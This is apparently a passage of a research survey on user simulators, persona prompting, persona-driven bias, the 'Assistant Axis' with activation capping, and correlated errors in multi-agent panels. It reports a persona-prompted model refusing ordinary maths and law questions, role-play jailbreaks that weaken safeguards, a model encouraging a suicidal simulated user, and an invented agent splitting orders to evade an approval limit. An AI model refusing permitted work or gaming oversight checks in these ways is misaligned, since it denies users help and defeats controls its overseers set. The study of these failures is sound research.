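Naous and colleagues tested whether a prompt could overcome this training. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user doesn't have the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered one in about 61% of cases. In another test, the assistant suggests a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original aim only 71% of the time, so an assistant practising with it could learn to change the subject.

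Naous and colleagues also trained a model, UserLM-8B, to predict the human side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. The model kept to its original aim 95% of the time and was much better at recognizing when to end a conversation. Training worked better when they started from a model without assistant training, which supports the explanation that such training makes models worse at simulating users.

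A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% on maths and coding tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8B also often added its own demands, such as a name for the function, which could lower the score.

A user model that works well in one setting may fail in another. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 for likeness and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant solved fewer problems with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow complex role instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

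### A user who changes the request

A simulated user with one fixed goal also never changes its mind. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built IntentFlux, a benchmark whose simulated users do. They started from tasks with checkable answers, such as programs, maths problems and database queries, and worked backwards to create conversations in which the user adds, deletes and replaces requirements before arriving at the original task.

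The detours contain two kinds of outdated information. A variant is a value the user later replaces, such as a programming language. A decoy is a requirement the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if following it would change the verdict on the answer.

The intent-drift gap is the share of tasks a model gets fully right when it receives the final request directly, minus the share it gets right when it has to work out the same request from the conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74 of 125 tasks directly and 23 after the conversations with the most changes:

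$$\frac{74}{125} - \frac{23}{125} = 0.592 - 0.184 = 0.408$$

| Model | Direct request | Few changes | Many changes | Gap (direct minus many) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.448 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 | 0.408 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
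| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.232 | 0.360 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.232 | 0.344 |

Conversation length alone does not explain the gap. In a control, the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it for the same number of turns. The average score, counting partial credit, was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a direct request and well above the 0.469 for the matching conversations with changes. But the model in the control also did not have to assemble the request from scattered pieces, so outdated information may not explain the whole gap.

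The conversations with many changes are also demanding by design, with up to five replaced values for each requirement. Few users are that indecisive.

A separate program that kept an up-to-date list of requirements raised the average score on conversations with a medium number of changes from 0.367 to 0.467. With a perfectly accurate list, the score was 0.549. Models still had trouble even when given the correct current requirements, perhaps because they were also given the old conversation.

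### A user who doesn't announce the change

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift-Bench++, in which the simulated user may change goals without saying so, whereas IntentFlux's user states every change. The researchers adapted shopping and airline tasks and linked each one to similar tasks that a program can also check. The user can switch to a related goal as their patience runs down, or when the agent's question touches on something they might reconsider.

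The opening request is faulty as well, because a model rewrites it to include one of eleven kinds of miscommunication, such as a missing requirement or a false assumption. Two model judges must then independently identify the same alteration, and a program checks the wording. The program also carries out both the true request and the request as written, to confirm that the fault has the intended effect. For example, leaving out a price limit should let in products that the user would reject.

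Every question uses up some of the user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent.

| Agent | Web shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks no questions | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Best published questioning method | 56.0 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
| Best of the researchers' own agents | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

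Questions helped most in retail service, where a misunderstanding can change an actual order. But poorly chosen questions can make an agent perform worse. One published method completed only 45.6% of the web-shopping tasks, fewer than the agent that asked nothing.

Drift-Bench++ takes its five user personas from a psychological theory of decision styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. A program decides how much each persona reveals, how patient it is and how readily it reconsiders. The language model only matches questions to requirements and puts the program's decisions into words. This should reduce the risk of persona collapse, since the differences between personas don't depend on the model's acting.

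To validate the personas, judges guessed the persona from the user's messages alone and judged whether conversations with the same persona were consistent. For every persona, the results were well above chance, which was 20% for the first task and 50% for the second. The personas are therefore distinct, but this doesn't show that real avoidant people talk to an assistant the way the simulated ones do.

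Zhang, Chao and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. Among sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% contained a mismatch between the request and the user's intent. Those sessions needed more tool calls and got lower ratings than similar sessions without a mismatch. This supports the choice of which problems to simulate, but not the choice of personas or how often their goals change.

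### Working out what another person knows

An assistant can also try to infer what someone has in mind without asking. A perspective-taking prompt has a model work out what another person knows, wants or would think before it answers. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called SimToM.

In one example, a woman fills a customer's cup with whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces it with oat milk, and she then adds cinnamon. When asked what milk she believes the customer received, a model often answers oat milk, which is what the customer received but not what she believes. SimToM splits the task into two prompts. In the first, the model identifies the events the woman knows about. In the second, it answers the question using only those events. The swap can't mislead the model because the second prompt leaves it out.

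On false-belief questions in the BigToM test, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 41% to 70.5%. In the ToMi test, GPT-4's rose from 25.5% to 87.75%, although step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 74.25%. Llama-2-13B got slightly worse on ToMi. Putting both steps in a single prompt worked much less well for GPT-3.5. These models are old, and newer ones may not need the two steps.

SimToM also uses a story that contains everything the woman saw, while an assistant rarely has such a complete record of what its user has seen. With this method, a model could recognize that the volunteer with the broken umbrellas hasn't read the agents' private discussion, but it couldn't learn that she dislikes crafts if she has never said so.

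In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a broader instruction on agents that had to work together. They told some agents to maintain a shared understanding and keep track of their teammates' states, while others had only a persona and the task. The study used four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four tasks from research on human teams.

The results depended on the task. In an investment game with three players, the instruction increased the share of investments in the common fund for every model, including from 0% to 83% for Claude. In a hiring task, each agent had different facts about the candidates, and the group had to pool them to find the best one. When messages were limited to 15 words, the instruction lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.5's final votes from 100% to 0%. Based on the logs, agents sometimes seem to have treated the instruction as a reason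 to be polite and agree early. The accuracy scores are all multiples of one third, probably because each condition had only one session of three agents, so chance could have had a large effect.

After every action, CollabSim also asked each agent about the state of the task, its partners' intentions and its own plan, then measured how similar the agents' answers were. Answers about partners' intentions were the least similar in three of the four tasks. In the hiring task, for example, their similarity was 0.856, compared with 0.912 for answers about the state of the task. In the fourth task, which involved drawing a map, answers about the agents' own plans were the least similar.

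Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that agents struggle most to agree on what their partners want. But their measure compares two agents' guesses with each other, and those guesses may be about different agents. In the map task, if the guide describes the follower's aim and the follower describes the guide's, their answers should differ even if both are right. CollabSim also records each agent's own plan, so researchers could compare an agent's guess with its partner's actual plan.

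## Bias, departure from the trained character and false agreement among personas

In Drift-Bench++, a program determines how each persona behaves. Most developers leave that to the language model, which has to fill in whatever a short description leaves out and may do so with a stereotype.

### A persona that declines to do maths

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave four models 19 personas that differed in race, gender, religion, disability or politics, such as "a Jewish person" or "a lifelong Republican". Each persona answered questions from 24 test sets in subjects including maths, programming, law and medicine. The researchers averaged the scores over three wordings of the persona instruction and three runs of each. Most of their results come from a June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5.

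When asked directly, this model answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. But with the persona of "a physically-disabled person", it often refused maths questions, citing its disability. It also refused a law question, on the grounds that it could not physically do legal research. Its average score was 33% lower than with the persona of "an able-bodied person", and the difference was significant in 23 of the 24 test sets. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors.

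The other errors are harder to notice because the model answers the question but gets it wrong. On college maths questions that it attempted as both personas, the model scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

On ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas did significantly worse than a plain "human" persona on at least one of the 24 test sets, compared with 42% on GPT-4-Turbo. Some personas could meet that criterion by chance, so the size of the drops is better evidence than these percentages. One of the instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages it to guess what such a person cannot do.

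Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little effect. Adding a relevant profession to the persona, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the bias considerably. But a developer can do this only if they know the task in advance.

### Whether the bias persists

The effect seems to have shrunk on exam questions. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found negligible and mostly random differences between personas on MMLU, though the results changed when they reformulated the task. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the accuracy of leading models varied by at most 0.8 percentage points across demographic personas. Having any persona could matter more. One model lost 5 to 6 points with every persona, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 8 to 13. Shifts that hardly depend on which persona is used are probably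 due more to the longer prompt than to the persona's identity.

Agents that carry out tasks in several steps may be more sensitive to personas. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested 23 demographic and professional personas on five kinds of task. The largest changes came in a card game. The table gives the scores for the six personas defined by race or origin.

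| Model | No persona | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 59.1 (from America) | 70.9 (Black) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 45.0 (from Africa) | 77.0 (White) |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 37.9 (White) | 57.9 (Asian) |

No single stereotype explains these scores, since the White persona scored highest with DeepSeek-V3 and lowest with Qwen3-235B. On two of the models, all six personas did worse than no persona, so part of the loss may come from how Cao and colleagues assigned the personas. They added an exchange at the start of the conversation that the baseline lacked. Testing a neutral persona would have shown how much of the loss this caused. Scores for operating a computer and querying a database changed much less, and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better at household tasks with most of the personas.

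Personas also affect how a model judges evidence. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks from studies of people. Personas made the models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models given political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret data on gun control correctly when the data supported the persona's politics. As in 2023, prompts meant to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

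Bias can affect which agent's answer a group adopts. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, gave agents prepared answers to hard science questions, half of them right and half wrong, and let the agents discuss them. In one comparison, they swapped the labels "woman" and "man" without changing the answers, and the group was 8.4% more likely to adopt an answer when it came from the agent labelled "woman". Across the three models, agents generally trusted male and White personas less than others, contrary to what the older results would suggest. Agents also yielded more readily to agents with the same persona.

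### Locating the default assistant among other characters

A persona also moves a model away from the character its developers trained. Marks and colleagues argued that training refines one character, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. A judge model removed the answers in which the model did not play the role. The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers to get one vector per role. They also averaged its activity over answers it gave as itself.

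Then they calculated the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters are at the other. The default assistant lies almost at the consultants' end, but it has intermediate positions on the other main directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues therefore define the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages,

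$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activity for the default assistant and $\bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the role vectors.

Pushing a model's activity along this axis changes how fully it takes on a role. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. The axis also exists in models without assistant training, and pushing those towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. This supports the view that developers build the Assistant out of helpful human characters in the training text.

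Most expert personas that developers use for work, such as consultants, engineers and analysts, are probably close to the model's default character. Playing a sentient cloud or a villain in a story requires a much larger departure from it.

### Which conversations move a model away

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues next had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. The target models, which had no assigned persona, stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

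The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on gradual drift over the conversation. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the default. Emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice, such as making a text rougher and more ironic, moved them away from it. A novelist could therefore move a model somewhat away from its default by asking for a distinctive narrator.

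*ContextEcho* reports less reassuring results for coding. In one long session, 17 of 23 models' scores for assistant-like manner fell by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences named Python as its favourite programming language, which is harmless. The change was often present at the first measurement instead of building up over the session. However, *ContextEcho* scored answers to unrelated questions, while Lu, Gallagher and colleagues scored internal activity during the work.

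To test whether departure from the assistant character leads to harm, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further a model was from the assistant end in the first turn, the more often it complied in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone predicts harm poorly, because a model can move away from the assistant without taking on a harmful character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

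### Capping the departure

To hold a model near its default, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues set a minimum for its position on the axis. At several layers of the network, a program replaces the internal activity $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ now has length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position on the axis and $\tau$ is the minimum. Suppose $\tau = 5$. If the position is 7, the second factor is $\min(2, 0) = 0$ and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the factor is −3, so the program adds $3v$ and brings the position up to 5. The researchers call this activation capping. They set $\tau$ close to the default assistant's own average position.

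People sometimes use role-play to weaken a model's safeguards, and the researchers tested capping on 1,100 such attempts. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic. They also replayed several worrying conversations, including one in which Llama had encouraged a simulated user who hinted at suicide. With capping, Llama recognized the distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

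None of the four ability tests involves fiction or idea generation. Capping limits how far a model can move towards an unusual character, but a developer who asks for a falconer or a villain wants the model to move that way. Capping could therefore make personas both safer and more alike. Running a creative test with and without capping would show whether it does.

Capping also has limits as a safeguard. *Social Priors* (2026) describes copies of Qwen that trusted and cooperated differently after further training. They had moved away from the assistant end, but capping did not remove the changes in behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, turned off Qwen's reasoning and used simulated users throughout.

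### Five personas, one mistake

Even if every persona stayed in character, their judgments would not be independent. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe two ways agents can agree on a mistake. In monoculture collapse, agents have the same blind spots because they run on the same or similar models. In conformity bias, they accept and repeat one another's errors in discussion. Both failures make a wrong answer look well checked, whereas diversity collapse reduces the group's range of ideas.

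Reid and colleagues illustrate both with invented cases. Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all misread a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. In a panel of strategists planning a product launch, one agent pushes for social media early on. The others go along with it, and the final plan omits the trade shows and business partnerships that would have suited the product.

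A small calculation shows how much the first failure matters. Suppose the volunteer with the broken umbrellas asks five personas whether a project needs a drill, and each persona is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or 1 in 3,125. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 0.2, or 1 in 5.

Personas on one model probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of projects mislead all five at once, and that on the other 90% each persona errs independently one time in nine. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, because $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$. The chance that all five are wrong is now

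$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^5 \approx 0.100$$

which is over 300 times the figure for independent errors.

| Errors | All five wrong | Majority wrong | Wrong, if all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column is the one that matters to the volunteer, who sees five matching answers and has to decide whether to trust them. She could trust them almost completely if the personas' errors were independent, but if half of each persona's errors are shared, agreement among all five is hardly more reliable than one persona's answer.

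These percentages are invented, but there is evidence that personas share errors. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on judging content such as hate speech while playing people from different demographic groups. The personas on each model largely agreed with one another and did not match the views of the real groups. The models also flagged too much content as harmful whatever the persona, so a panel of such personas would confirm the mistake.

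### Whether well-behaved personas make a well-behaved group

Reid and colleagues warn that individually safe agents may not be safe together. Role theory, a framework from sociology and social psychology, offers one reason. In this theory, much of people's behaviour follows from their role in a particular setting, and other people's expectations help to keep them in that role. For example, the same person can be careful as a club's treasurer and reckless when driving with old friends.

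Suppose a developer tests a safety-officer persona alone and finds that it objects to dangerous plans. In a group, the other agents' messages become part of its prompt. If the designer and marketer agents treat each objection as a detail to fix, the most plausible next line for a safety officer may be to suggest a small change that lets the plan go ahead. The group then approves a dangerous plan even though every persona passed its test when tested alone. The developer could hold each persona fixed, but the group would lose some of the ability to adapt that made it worth using.

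This is an argument by analogy with people, and no measurement yet supports it directly. Role theory implies only that a test of one member is weak evidence about the group, not that groups behave worse than their members. The closest experimental result concerns stability rather than harm. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable.

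Conflicting goals could produce a similar outcome without any change of persona. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented cases, one agent keeps a shop's shelves full and another limits the money tied up in stock. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents do well on their own measures, but the shop loses its bulk discounts.

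Researchers could test the role-theory argument by giving the same personas the same risky decisions, alone and in groups, and counting the harmful choices. A third condition, with several copies of the model talking without personas, would show whether the roles or the conversation caused any difference.

### Reducing shared error

Personas can also make a model more careful. The safety-monitor persona, for example, increased refusals of harmful requests. A critic in the group may reduce conformity, and Reid and colleagues regard the lack of one as a risk factor. But a critic that runs on the same model may overlook the same problem as the rest of the group.

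Using different models only partly addresses that weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote failed to select an available right answer on about 14% of questions.

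Different brand names are therefore only a rough guide to whether models are independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models tested got the same six wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct check. The check counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. A developer could run this check on the intended task before choosing models for a panel.

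Collecting each agent's answer before the discussion prevents copying, at least in the first round. Reid and colleagues note that agents can also conform when they see one another's votes. They suggest changing the speaking order and tracking how often agents abandon a correct answer when the majority is wrong. These measures don't remove a blind spot that the agents had from the start. In the half-shared example, all five personas would still be wrong together 10% of the time even if they answered in isolation.

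Five more personas on the same model would leave that figure at about 10%, but a person who independently caught half of the unanimous errors would reduce it to 5%. People may check less carefully when five experts appear to agree, so a reviewer should perhaps form an opinion before seeing the panel's answer. For the question about the drill, the volunteer could try to build one of the projects before the children arrive.
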